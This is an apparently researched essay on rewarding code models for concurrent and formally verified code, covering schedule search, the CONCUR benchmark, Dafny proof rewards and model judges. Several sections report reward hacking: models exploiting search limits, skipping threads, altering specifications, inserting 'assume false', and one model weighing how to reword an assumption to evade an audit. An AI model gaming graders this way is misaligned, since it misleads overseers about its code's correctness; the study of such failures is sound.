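$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{d-1}}$$

The 1/n is the chance that the thread that must wait gets the lowest priority, which keeps it from running too soon. Each further constraint needs a change point at one particular step, and the chance of that is 1/k.

For the withdrawal, with two threads and four steps, the guaranteed minimum chance of finding the error in one run is 1 in 8. The actual chance is 1 in 4, because whichever thread goes first, the error appears if the change point comes right after that thread's check. Eleven runs give a 95% chance of finding it, compared with about 30,000 ordinary runs in the earlier example.

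PCT also did much better than its guarantee on larger programs. Burckhardt and colleagues ran three programs with depth-2 bugs a million times each under heavy load, and the bugs never appeared. PCT found them in 70%, 16% and 0.2% of runs, compared with guarantees of 0.01%, 0.002% and 0.03%. It can beat the guarantee because there are often several ways to trigger the same bug, and their probabilities add up. In a fourth program, PCT found a depth-1 bug in 49.2% of runs, slightly below the guaranteed 50%, because the tool sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that is making no progress.

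PCT does badly on errors that need many thread switches in a precise order. Mukherjee, Deligiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Controlled Concurrency Testing*, wrote a program that fails only if ten messages from two senders arrive in one exact pattern. PCT triggered the failure in 0.97% of runs when the required pattern was nine messages from one sender and then one from the other, and never when the required pattern alternated between senders. Their own scheduler, which uses reinforcement learning to steer towards program states it has rarely reached, found each failure in just over 10% of runs. This learning guides the search for schedules and does not train a code model.

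### What a search would add to each training step

Suppose a training task uses 4 threads and 1,000 synchronisation steps, and each controlled run takes 10 milliseconds on one processor core. Each training step includes 512 rollouts to grade, as in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example. The table shows the computation needed for a 95% chance of finding a bug if PCT's chance of finding it in each run is only the guaranteed minimum.

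| Bug depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for 95% | Core time per rollout | Core time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | 2 minutes | 17 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 4 million | 12 million | 33 hours | 17,000 hours |

Searching to depth 2 for all 5.3 million rollouts in that example would take about 20 core-years. At an assumed price of 4 cents per core-hour, that is about $7,000, a very small expense for a large laboratory. Searching to depth 3 would cost a thousand times as much.

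Search time depends heavily on how long each run takes. Fray explored 14,800 schedules of one benchmark program in ten minutes, or about 40 milliseconds each. At that speed, these searches would take four times as long. If each run first had to spend two seconds starting a server, the depth-2 search would take nearly seven hours per rollout. More steps also weaken the guarantee. Burckhardt and colleagues tested a version of Firefox with 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, for which the depth-2 guarantee is only 1 in 36 million.

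A developer could reduce the computing time by searching only programs that pass ordinary tests and by stopping at the first failure. The search also doesn't have to be 95% reliable, because in the earlier invented example the safer locking style came out ahead once the grader caught more than 30% of races. If each run has a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing a race, reaching 30% takes about 1,430 runs, or 14 seconds. The remaining false passes would be fairly random, since the same racy program might pass one search and fail the next. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, random false passes did much less damage than consistent ones.

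Running one thread at a time leaves the other cores idle. *Multicore Acceleration of Priority-Based Schedulers for Concurrency Bug Detection* describes a parallel form of PCT that is five times faster on an eight-core machine. A grader has little need for this version, because it can test eight schedules at once, one on each core.

### Searching every schedule

Model checking searches all possible thread schedules instead of sampling them at random. NASA's Java PathFinder runs a Java program on its own interpreter. When more than one thread could go next, it saves the program's state, tries one choice, and later returns to try the others. If two sequences of choices lead to the same state, it explores what follows only once.

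Partial-order reduction saves more work by skipping orders that differ only in how they arrange steps that don't affect each other. Two threads of ten steps have 184,756 possible orders. If only the check and the subtraction in each thread access the account, and all the other steps use the thread's own data, six of those orders need testing.

With the payout assertion, Java PathFinder would be certain to find the error in the faulty withdrawal. A completed search of the repaired version would show that two withdrawals of 80 from a balance of 100 are safe under every thread order. Checking other amounts or a third thread would require another search, whereas a formal proof can cover them all.

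Java PathFinder is slow and often can't run real software. It needs hand-written replacements for the native-code parts of Java's library, and it couldn't run any of the 2,664 tests Li and colleagues tried. Switching between threads also doesn't reproduce the effects of weak memory, such as two threads that each set a flag but don't see that the other has set its own. Tools such as GenMC and Nidhugg can follow weak-memory rules. *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025) describes them as exploring all executions of programs without loops, so developers first have to limit how many times each loop can run.

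### Simulating the whole system

Threads are only one source of unpredictable timing. In a program spread over several machines, messages may arrive late or twice, disks may fail, and a server may restart halfway through a withdrawal. Deterministic simulation lets one program control all of this. The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, ran a simulated cluster in a single process, with an artificial network, disks and clock. A random number generator decided when messages arrived and what broke. Restarting the generator from the same number, called a seed, reproduced the run exactly.

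Suppose a server pays out 80 and crashes before recording the payment, and the customer's request then goes to a second server. A simulator can repeat this sequence with different delays until both servers pay. As with threads, it counts the run as a failure only if someone has written an assertion that payouts never exceed 100. Simulation has no general guarantee like PCT's, and the simulated network or disk may lack a fault that real ones have.

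FoundationDB's developers had to design the database for simulation from the start. Antithesis (2026) sells a service that simulates customers' existing software, and announced in April that coding agents could use it without human help. The company claims to test "years of real-world production in a few hours", but its press release gives no measurements. The release presents the service as a way for agents to correct their code and doesn't mention training rewards.

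### CONCUR, a working grader

The closest thing to a ready-made grader for concurrent code is the benchmark *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), which used Java PathFinder to check programs written by 23 language models. It has 115 problems: 43 adapted from a textbook on Java concurrency, and 72 variations that Google's Gemini wrote and the researchers checked.

Each problem sets a small number of threads and repetitions. The model must write a complete program in one file, including the main method that starts it. A program passes if it compiles and Java PathFinder finds no deadlock, data race, uncaught exception or other fault within fixed limits on search depth and time. The depth limit is ten times the number of steps the reference solution needed, and the time limit is 9 seconds in the published example. At 9 seconds each, grading 5.3 million rollouts would take at most about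 1.5 core-years.

| Model | Passed on first attempt | Passed in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 12.2% |

The table shows the top five models and the lowest-scoring one. All date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better. The gap between one attempt and three is encouraging for training because it means that models often fail a problem once and pass it on another try. Many groups of rollouts would therefore contain the mixture of rewards that GRPO needs.

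Huang and colleagues also looked at CodeBLEU, which takes less compute and scores a program by how closely it resembles the reference. It was a poor guide to correctness. Mistral 7B averaged 0.50, higher than WizardCoder 33B at 0.46, although WizardCoder passed 41.7% of the problems on its first attempt.

To check the grader, Huang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of 115 of the 829 programs that had passed on the first attempt. They confirmed 106 (92%) as correct. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that didn't interact, and one had incomplete classes.

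This is good evidence that most passes were deserved, but we can learn little from it about how many wrong programs the grader catches. Many of the 1,816 rejected programs didn't compile, and any test would have rejected those. Huang and colleagues also didn't check whether any of the rejected programs were correct. They count a program as wrong if Java PathFinder crashes or runs out of resources, although they acknowledge that such results can be inconclusive.

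CONCUR would probably pass the faulty withdrawal. The benchmark's "race condition" label refers to data races, and the withdrawal has none. Java PathFinder can check assertions, but CONCUR doesn't add any to the generated programs. A developer who wanted to use CONCUR for training would have to write assertions for each task.

The limits also rule out some kinds of programs and bugs. Huang and colleagues left out problems that needed databases, user interfaces or outside libraries. They use a shared counter to argue that more threads or repetitions would add states to search but no new kinds of behaviour. That is reasonable for a counter, and most known concurrency bugs need only two threads. But a queue that moves its contents to a larger array after 64 items might have a race in the move that a test adding six items would never reach.

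A model in training might also learn to exploit the search's limits. If a search that runs out of time counts as a pass, a model could earn rewards by writing programs with so many states that the search never reaches the bug. If it counts as a failure, the reward favours programs with very few schedules, including some that barely use concurrency.

### Turning a search into a reward

A schedule search produces many results per program, and the developer has to combine them into one reward. Suppose a racy program fails 3 of 12,000 controlled runs. If the reward is the share of runs it passes, it gets 0.99975, almost the same as a correct program. In the earlier group of two correct, four racy and two broken programs, the correct ones would have an advantage only about 0.0006 higher than the racy ones.

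GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this difference much larger. If a group has four correct programs that score 1 and four racy ones that score 0.99975, the standard deviation is 0.000125. The correct programs then get an advantage of +1 and the racy ones −1. Adding a constant to the denominator would bring both closer to zero. But the same division would turn a single spurious failure into a heavy penalty. Wang and colleagues, whose work on partial credit came up earlier, leave this division out.

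Basing the reward on how many runs finish without a failure also encourages the wrong kind of repair. A change that makes a race ten times rarer without fixing it would score slightly higher than the original code.

The alternative is to give a reward of 0 if the search finds even one failing schedule. Correct and racy programs then get clearly different rewards, but many groups may contain no correct program and so give no training signal. If a model gets the locking right in 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight will have no correct program. All-or-nothing rewards often cause this problem even with ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of groups gave no training signal, and their weighted partial credit kept the share below 25% for most of training.

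Their method gives more weight to tests that most rollouts fail, but this weighting is hard to apply to thread schedules. Every rollout can be run on the same test, whereas a schedule orders the steps of a particular program, so a schedule that breaks one program may have no equivalent in another.

A developer could instead give rewards in stages, as CodeRL did. For example, a program could get 0.3 for passing the single-threaded tests and 1 if the search also finds no race. In the group of eight, the correct programs would get an advantage of +1.63, the racy ones −0.27 and the broken ones −1.09, so the model would learn from both kinds of mistake. But in a group of six racy and two broken programs, the racy ones would get +0.58, the same as they would without the search. The small reward helps a weak model get started, but it also reinforces races until the model begins to write correct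 programs.

### One big lock, or no sharing at all

A program can avoid every race by running in a single thread. Huang and colleagues found that models often used classes designed for many threads but ran everything in one. One program tracked vehicles with a map that threads can safely share, but its main method never started a second thread, so Java PathFinder found nothing wrong with it.

CONCUR counts the threads and rejects any program that uses only one. The researchers judged that 19 of the 23 rejected programs they examined were designed for concurrent use but never started the threads. The rule is needed partly because each model writes its own main method. If the grader supplied the code that starts the threads and calls the model's functions, a model couldn't pass by leaving the threads out.

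Counting a program's threads doesn't show whether they share anything. One program that passed CONCUR was supposed to let two threads update a server's status, but each thread created its own copy, so they never interacted.

Security training has had a similar problem. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that models rewarded for avoiding insecure code learned to write no code, which was always secure. The developers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because refusing is sometimes right.

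One global lock is harder to rule out. If every withdrawal in a bank program takes the same lock, whichever account it uses, the program has no races, and a single lock can't produce circular waits. So the program would pass any of these searches, but only one customer could withdraw money at a time. That may be good engineering for a small program, so a grader shouldn't reject it unless the task requires operations to overlap.

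If a task requires that withdrawals from different accounts be able to run concurrently, a controlled scheduler can test for this. The scheduler pauses one thread while it holds the lock for a withdrawal from account X, then checks whether another thread can finish a withdrawal from account Y. The second withdrawal can finish if each account has its own lock, but not if all accounts share a global lock. Somebody would have to write such a test for each task.

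Rewarding speed is a more general remedy. *RLPF* (2026) found that a reward for correctness alone left many correct programs slower than the baseline. It added bonuses for beating the baseline and for approaching an expert's solution, and in one parallel task the trained model wrote a correct program that ran about 101 times faster than the baseline. For concurrent code, the grader would have to measure speed in a separate run without the controlled scheduler, which runs only one thread at a time.

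Rewarding speed makes missed races more harmful. Releasing a lock early often makes a program faster, so if the grader misses the resulting race, the racy program can get a higher reward than the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several ways to combine rewards for correctness and speed, including some that give no credit for speed unless the program is correct. It notes that a correct but slow program can then get the same reward as a failure. For example, a correct program slowed by a global lock might get no more reward than one with a race.

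No published training run seems to have used a schedule search to reward a code model, although a company could be doing this privately. The budget for depth-2 bugs suggests that computing time isn't the main obstacle for small programs. Writing assertions and test code for thousands of tasks may be harder. Some related work deals with races in training data. For *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (2026), researchers had four language models write parallel programs that each contained a deliberate data race. Programs like these would also be good for testing a grader before training, since a developer would already know that each one should fail.

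## Machine-checked proofs as a reward

A schedule search covers only the inputs and thread counts that someone chose to run. A program verifier can cover every input and thread count because it analyses the program's text instead of running it. The developer supplies a specification, and the verifier either proves that the program always meets it or reports which parts it could not prove. A grader can turn that result into a reward, but training then pushes the model to satisfy the specification, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

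### How a verifier works

The function below returns the position of the first x in an array, or the array's length if x does not occur. It is simplified from an example in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues.

```
find(a, x) returns i:
    ensures 0 <= i <= length(a)
    ensures if i < length(a), then a[i] == x
    ensures no element before position i equals x

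    i = 0
    while i < length(a):
        invariant 0 <= i <= length(a)
        invariant no element before position i equals x
        if a[i] == x: return i
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

The `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true before every pass through the loop. From this text, the verifier derives a list of proof obligations, each a small logical claim:

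1. Both invariants hold when the loop starts, because i is 0 and there are no earlier elements.
2. If they hold before a pass that doesn't find x, they still hold after it.
3. If a pass finds x, returning i satisfies the specification.
4. If the loop runs out of elements, i equals the length, and returning it satisfies the specification.
5. The function never reads outside the array.
6. The loop ends, because length(a) − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.

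The verifier sends each claim to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula is written so that only values that break the claim make it true. If the solver shows that there are none, the claim holds. The array, x and i are all unknowns in these formulas, so a single check covers a pass at any position in an array of any length. The invariants hold at the start and every pass preserves them, so by induction they hold after any number of passes. The proof covers every input without running the function on any of them.

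Finding the invariants is usually the hard part. Without the second invariant, the verifier can't prove that no earlier element equals x, so it rejects a correct function. It may also run out of time on a correct proof. Both are false fails, and false passes are much rarer. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) point out that the verifier for Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, may fail to confirm a valid specification but, barring bugs in the tool, never accepts an invalid one.

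Machine-checked proofs take people a lot of work to write. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. According to Yan and colleagues, proving seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If models could write the proofs, the labor required would matter much less.

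### Rewarding partial proofs

In an October 2026 study, Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train models on two tasks. In code generation, the model gets a specification and writes both the program and the annotations that the verifier needs, such as loop invariants. In annotation repair, it gets a specification and a correct program, and writes only the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns per attempt, in which it can run the verifier, read which obligations failed and revise its work.

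On hard tasks, a pass-or-fail reward leaves many groups with nothing but failures. The reward in this study therefore measures how much of the proof is complete. It sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions (the `ensures` lines), preconditions (what a caller must establish), safety (such as staying inside an array), loop invariants, and termination. If r_c is the share of the required obligations in category c that a program meets, and w_c is the weight of that category, a partial proof scores

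$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where the sums include only the categories that the task requires. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. The software counts the required obligations before the attempt starts, so a model gains nothing by adding trivial invariants and proving those.

Partial credit can go to useless programs. Suppose that each `ensures` line in the search function counts as one obligation. A program that ignores the array's contents and always returns length(a) meets the first two and scores about 0.67. A bonus of 2 for a complete proof keeps real solutions well ahead of this, and penalties put cheating below honest failure:

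| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the given specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

An audit checks for both kinds of cheating by comparing the submitted program's specification with the original and searching for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. In Dafny, for example, the line `assume false` makes everything after it provable. On DafnyBench, one of the two training collections, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero.

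In one attempt, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model recognized this and added an assumption that made the verifier report no errors, but the audit penalized it. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. The audit checks for such constructs against a list, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it can catch only what the list covers.

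The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks for which the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, submitted a complete proof that passed the audit.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4 | 76.7 |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1 | 68.8 |
| HumanEval-Verus, code generation | 17.2 | 36.6 |

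DafnyBench contains human-written programs, mostly textbook algorithms, data structures and small libraries. SWE-Proof starts from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and specifies the behaviour each fix requires. The model writes a small Python program with that behaviour, and the Nagini verifier checks it. HumanEval-Verus uses Rust and the Verus verifier. The model in that row had trained only on Dafny, so some of what it learned carried over to another language.

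The model scored 71.0% on DafnyBench code generation when trained with a pass-or-fail reward and 93.5% when trained with partial credit under otherwise identical settings. On annotation repair, it scored 75.2% with the pass-or-fail reward, solving only two fewer tasks than with partial credit. Fine-tuning the model on reference solutions lowered its code generation score to 53.2%. Part of the gain in code generation came from a second model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen, which tried to complete each proof. Without the second model, the trained model scored 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

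These scores are probably somewhat too high. Ma and colleagues report results from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, and DafnyBench has only 124 of those for code generation. They give the number for SWE-Proof as 109, but a score of 56.3% is impossible on 109 tasks, since solving 61 gives 56.0% and solving 62 gives 56.9%. All the SWE-Proof figures above fit a sample of 32, so the perfect score may rest on fewer tasks than stated. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on DafnyBench code generation and 97.3% on SWE-Proof without this training, so the study may mostly show a smaller model catching up.

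Checking the proofs added little to training time. Calls to Dafny's verifier were limited to 30 seconds and calls to Nagini to 90. A training step took about an hour on 32 GPUs, mostly to generate text and update the model. With a 30-second limit, checking every rollout in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example once would take at most about five years of machine time, although a model that verifies after each revision needs several checks per rollout.

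### When the specification is too weak

If the search function's specification lacked its third `ensures` line, a program that always returned length(a) would satisfy it, and the verifier would accept the program. The audit would also pass it, because the program doesn't change the specification.

In a May 2026 thesis, Tan reports this happening in a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming puzzles translated into Dafny, with another 265 for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the specification or used a known way of switching off the proof. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. Over the next 70 steps, it fell to 0.539 while the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752.

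That divergence suggests ordinary overfitting, but Tan found a more serious problem in the logged attempts at five of the validation puzzles. The specification for one puzzle, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

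Five puzzles are too few to show how common such specifications are. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks, and kept 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, did not give away too much and were not trivial. On the filtered set, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 within 30 steps. The filter kept only 294 of the 443 tasks that came from DafnyBench. It removed some just for being easy, and a model's ratings can be wrong, but part of the 93.5% in the later study may come from very weak specifications.

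Tan had more success after letting a 30-billion-parameter model read the verifier's error messages and revise its program up to three times. It solved 31.1% of held-out tasks, up from 5.4%. The thesis's abstract compares the 31.1% with 9.7% for the earlier run on the filtered tasks, but that run used a smaller model, allowed only one attempt and included partial credit in the score.

Yan and colleagues gave models the opposite task, which was to write a specification for existing code. When the reward depended only on whether the result verified, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial specifications. More of their outputs verified, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If P is what a specification requires of the input and Q is what it guarantees about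 the result, the new specification has to satisfy

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The specification must accept every input that the reference accepts and, for those inputs, guarantee at least as much. Dafny can check both conditions. A specification for the search function without the third `ensures` line would fail, because a function that always returns the length would satisfy it but not the reference.

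This reward slightly reduced the share of outputs that verified, but it stopped quality from falling. On 300 programs that each combined several functions, the largest model's output verified 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The method still needs reference specifications, and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote those for the training data. A new specification that matched a weak reference could still earn the full reward.

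### The cost of a good specification

The main objection to using proofs as a reward is that they move the difficulty from the program to the specification. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, just as a tester has to decide what output is right. If that decision is wrong, the verifier certifies a program that does the wrong thing.

Defenders of proof argue that a specification can be much shorter than the code, and so easier to get right. A sorting routine's specification, for example, needs only two statements, whatever algorithm the routine uses. The argument is weaker for ordinary software. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, where specifications often refer to project-specific concepts. In SWE-Proof's annotation repair tasks, an average of 122 of the 158 lines given to the model are specifications.

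A developer can review a specification once and then use it to grade any number of attempts. For example, the same queue specification can apply to a version with a single lock and to one with no locks. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs, or 4.4 hours each. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take 4,400 hours, roughly two working years. A large laboratory could easily afford that, though specifications for real systems would cost far more.

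Review won't catch everything, since even a one-line requirement that a result not be negative ended up in Tan's data. An easy precaution would be to test deliberately useless programs against each specification before training. If a program that just returns 0 verifies, the specification is too weak. This test would have caught the cowbell puzzle but not the farm puzzle, whose specification was correct but gave away the answer.

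Developers can also have models write the specifications, but this brings back some of the original problem. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), models generated the benchmark's specifications, axioms and reference proofs, and language models also act as the auditors and judges in its quality checks. A score of 100% therefore means only that the programs met requirements that other models had written.

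### Proving the withdrawal

In a sequential program, an array changes only when the program writes to it. If another thread can write to it, a loop invariant may become false between two steps of a correct function. A proof about concurrent code therefore needs rules about what other threads may do.

For the withdrawal, a lock invariant is enough. This is a statement that must be true whenever the lock is free. Let `paid` be the total of all successful withdrawals, a variable that exists only for the proof. If the account starts with 100, the invariant is

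$$\text{balance} \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{balance} + \text{paid} = 100$$

The threads must also follow a lock discipline:

- A thread may read or change the balance only while it holds the lock.
- When a thread takes the lock, it may assume the invariant but nothing else about the balance.
- Before a thread releases the lock, it must make the invariant true again.

In the repaired code, a thread takes the lock and checks that the balance covers the amount. It still holds the lock when it subtracts, so the balance can't become negative. The balance falls by the same amount that `paid` rises, so their sum is still 100. If the balance doesn't cover the amount, the thread changes neither value. The invariant therefore holds whenever the thread releases the lock.

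When the faulty code takes the lock again to subtract, the proof may assume only that the balance isn't negative. The variable `enough` records that the balance was at least 80 earlier, but the balance could have dropped to 20 since. The verifier can't prove that the balance will stay at or above zero, so it rejects the code without trying any schedules.

The proof of the repaired code covers any number of threads, because they all follow the same discipline. But the invariant is an incomplete specification, because a function that refuses every withdrawal also preserves it. The specification must also state when the function may refuse, and it needs a precondition that the amount is positive. Without that precondition, a withdrawal of −50 would raise the balance to 150 and lower `paid` to −50, and the sum would still be 100.

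### Ownership, interference and waiting

Concurrent separation logic expresses the lock discipline as ownership of memory. A thread may write to a memory location only while it owns that location. When the lock is free, it holds ownership of the balance. A thread gains ownership by taking the lock and gives it back by releasing the lock. Two threads can't own the balance at once, so they can't have a data race on it. A proof about a thread that uses account X doesn't have to cover threads that use only account Y, because they own separate memory.

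*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Iris, a framework for proving concurrent programs correct with separation logic. Proving a single non-trivial lemma, or intermediate result, in Iris can take an expert hours or days. The proof must cover every way the threads can interleave and share state, and the lemma's form gives little indication of what to try next.

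Some programs share memory without such clear transfers of ownership, and proofs about them can use rely-guarantee reasoning. The proof gives each thread a rely and a guarantee. The rely lists the changes by other threads that the thread can tolerate, and the guarantee limits the changes that the thread makes itself. Every change that one thread's guarantee permits must be allowed by the relies of all the others.

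Suppose one thread withdraws and all the others only deposit. The withdrawing thread can rely on the others never to lower the balance. If the balance was at least 80 at the check, it is still at least 80 at the subtraction, so even the faulty withdrawal code is correct here. A second withdrawing thread can lower the balance between those two steps, which breaks the proof. A grader therefore can't judge such a function properly without knowing how the rest of the program uses it.

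Invariants rule out bad states, but they don't require the program to make progress. A withdrawal that is refused but keeps the lock blocks all later withdrawals without ever making the balance negative. Liveness properties rule this out by requiring that something eventually happens, such as every withdrawal returning a result. Deadlock and starvation both violate that requirement.

A verifier can prevent many deadlocks with fairly simple obligations, such as requiring each function to release the locks it takes and each thread to take numbered locks in increasing order. Starvation is harder to rule out, because a thread may keep trying to take a lock and always lose to another thread. The proof needs an assumption that the scheduler keeps giving every thread a turn, and some quantity that falls while the thread waits, such as its place in a queue.

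None of the three training studies appears to have used concurrent programs. Ma and colleagues trained on textbook algorithms and programs that capture the behaviour of Python fixes, and none of their five categories of obligation covers locks or interference between threads. Tan used tasks from programming puzzles and similar collections, and the *Re:Form* data covered sorting, searching, arithmetic and data structures. These studies are good evidence that a verifier can provide a useful reward for sequential code, but they don't test whether a model can learn to find lock invariants this way.

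Partial credit might extend fairly naturally to concurrent code, since a broken lock invariant is a failed proof obligation, much like a broken loop invariant. Nagini already requires proofs to track permission to read and write memory, so training on SWE-Proof gives models practice in one part of verifying concurrent code.

### Designs that a tool can check

A developer can also check a concurrent design before anyone writes the code. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them, and TLC is its model checker. *SysMoBench* (2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies that use TLA+, for systems such as databases and the protocols that keep several servers in agreement.

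A TLA+ description of the withdrawal would need to include the balance, the current holder of the lock and each thread's position in the code. TLC would quickly find the schedule that leaves the balance at −60. But if the description combines the check and the subtraction into one step, TLC finds nothing wrong, because no other thread can act between them. The design is then correct, but the code may still release the lock between the two.

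Rewarding a model for designs that pass TLC would therefore not be enough, because the grader would also have to check whether each design matches the code. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested TLA+ descriptions of 400 short Python functions for both. To check the match, they compared the states each description reached with those reached by a reference description. GPT-4o had drafted the references, and three programmers had spent two months checking and correcting them.

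With two worked examples in the prompt, the best model tested, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a description that TLC could check without failure for 66.25% of the functions within three tries. On average, its descriptions reproduced 49.55% of the reference states. Without the examples, it still wrote a description that TLC could check for 61.00% of the functions, but the average share of reference states reproduced fell to 4.38%. This measure is strict and may penalise some faithful descriptions, but a reward based only on TLC's result would have missed nearly all of that drop.

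Rewriting the Python functions as explicit state machines raised the similarity to 68.54% but lowered the share with a working description to 56.00%. Newer models may do much better than DeepSeek-V3. The functions are also sequential puzzles, so these results are weak evidence about concurrency. *SysMoBench* is more relevant because it tests whether models can describe real concurrent and distributed systems. Its simplest example is a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads keep checking until it is free. The model has to work out what each function does, describe it in TLA+ and state the properties that TLC should check.

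Someone still has to connect the design to the code. One way is to prove that every step of the code corresponds to a step that the design allows, which can take as much work as proving the code correct directly. Testing takes less work but, like any testing, can miss rare inputs and schedules. Tan reports that Amazon Web Services tested the production code for Cedar, its language for access rules, against a formal specification.

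Ma and colleagues measured a similar gap in SWE-Proof by asking the model for both a proved Nagini program and a repair to the actual project. Over training, the share of held-out issues whose repairs passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proofs may not have caused the improvement, because the reward also included test results for the repair. In the final evaluation, the model proved its Nagini program for 95 of the 109 issues, but only 79 of the repairs passed. At least 16 issues therefore had a valid proof but a repair that failed the tests.

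## Language models as judges of code

A language model can also grade a program by reading it. It might detect the gap between the check and the subtraction in the faulty withdrawal and give the program a low score, even if the bad schedule never occurs.

Reading the code helps most when failures are rare. Antithesis describes a data race that had been in the SQLite database since 2010. SQLite's developers could never reproduce it in ordinary use, so they had to add test code that forced the failure to confirm their fix. The faulty code could be read the whole time, although the developers apparently overlooked the problem for about 15 years.

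### Opinions and failing runs

The simplest model grader is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that is given the task and the program and asked for a score. The developer needs no answer key and no training data, but a score of 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning and may change with the wording of the prompt.

A reward model learns to grade code from programs already labelled right or wrong. Mistakes in the labels carry over into its judgement. If the labels come from ordinary tests, nearly every racy program in the training data is labelled correct.

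A rubric splits the grade into questions that a judge answers one at a time. For the withdrawal, the questions might be whether the thread holds the lock from the check to the subtraction, and whether every path out of the function releases the lock. People can review a list like this more easily than a bare score, but it fits only the designs its author had in mind. A correct withdrawal might replace the lock with an atomic operation that changes the balance only if no other thread has changed it since the check. It would fail under this rubric even if the judge answered every question accurately. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem in medicine, where models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 for models trained on rubrics written with them.

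An agent can go further and try to make the program fail. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview writes code to trigger a suspected bug, compiles it, runs it, and revises its guess if nothing happens. Cloudflare treats a suspected flaw without a working proof as speculation. That standard is useful for grading too, because a developer can check the agent's claim by rerunning the failing program.

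### Finding 21 known logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which are errors where a program breaks a rule it should follow, usually without crashing or doing anything else an automatic tool would notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the benchmark had 21 known bugs from SQLite and three libraries that compress data or handle images. The model got the unfixed code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if one of the inputs gave different results on the unfixed and fixed versions.

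The table shows how many bugs Claude Mythos 5 found from the source code alone, and how many it found when the researchers also told it which rule the bug broke.

| Method | Source code only | Broken rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model found by reading |

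An informal proof is an argument for correctness that no proof tool checks. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that lead to a particular result.

Supplying the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found, and raised the number that informal proofs found from 8 to all 21. The model could evidently follow the code but often lacked the rule it needed to recognize the bug. This suggests that a specification helps a judge even without a formal proof. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the program broke, while a real specification might list 50 rules of which the program breaks one. But the result may carry over to small tasks like the withdrawal, where one sentence about payouts covers most of what matters.

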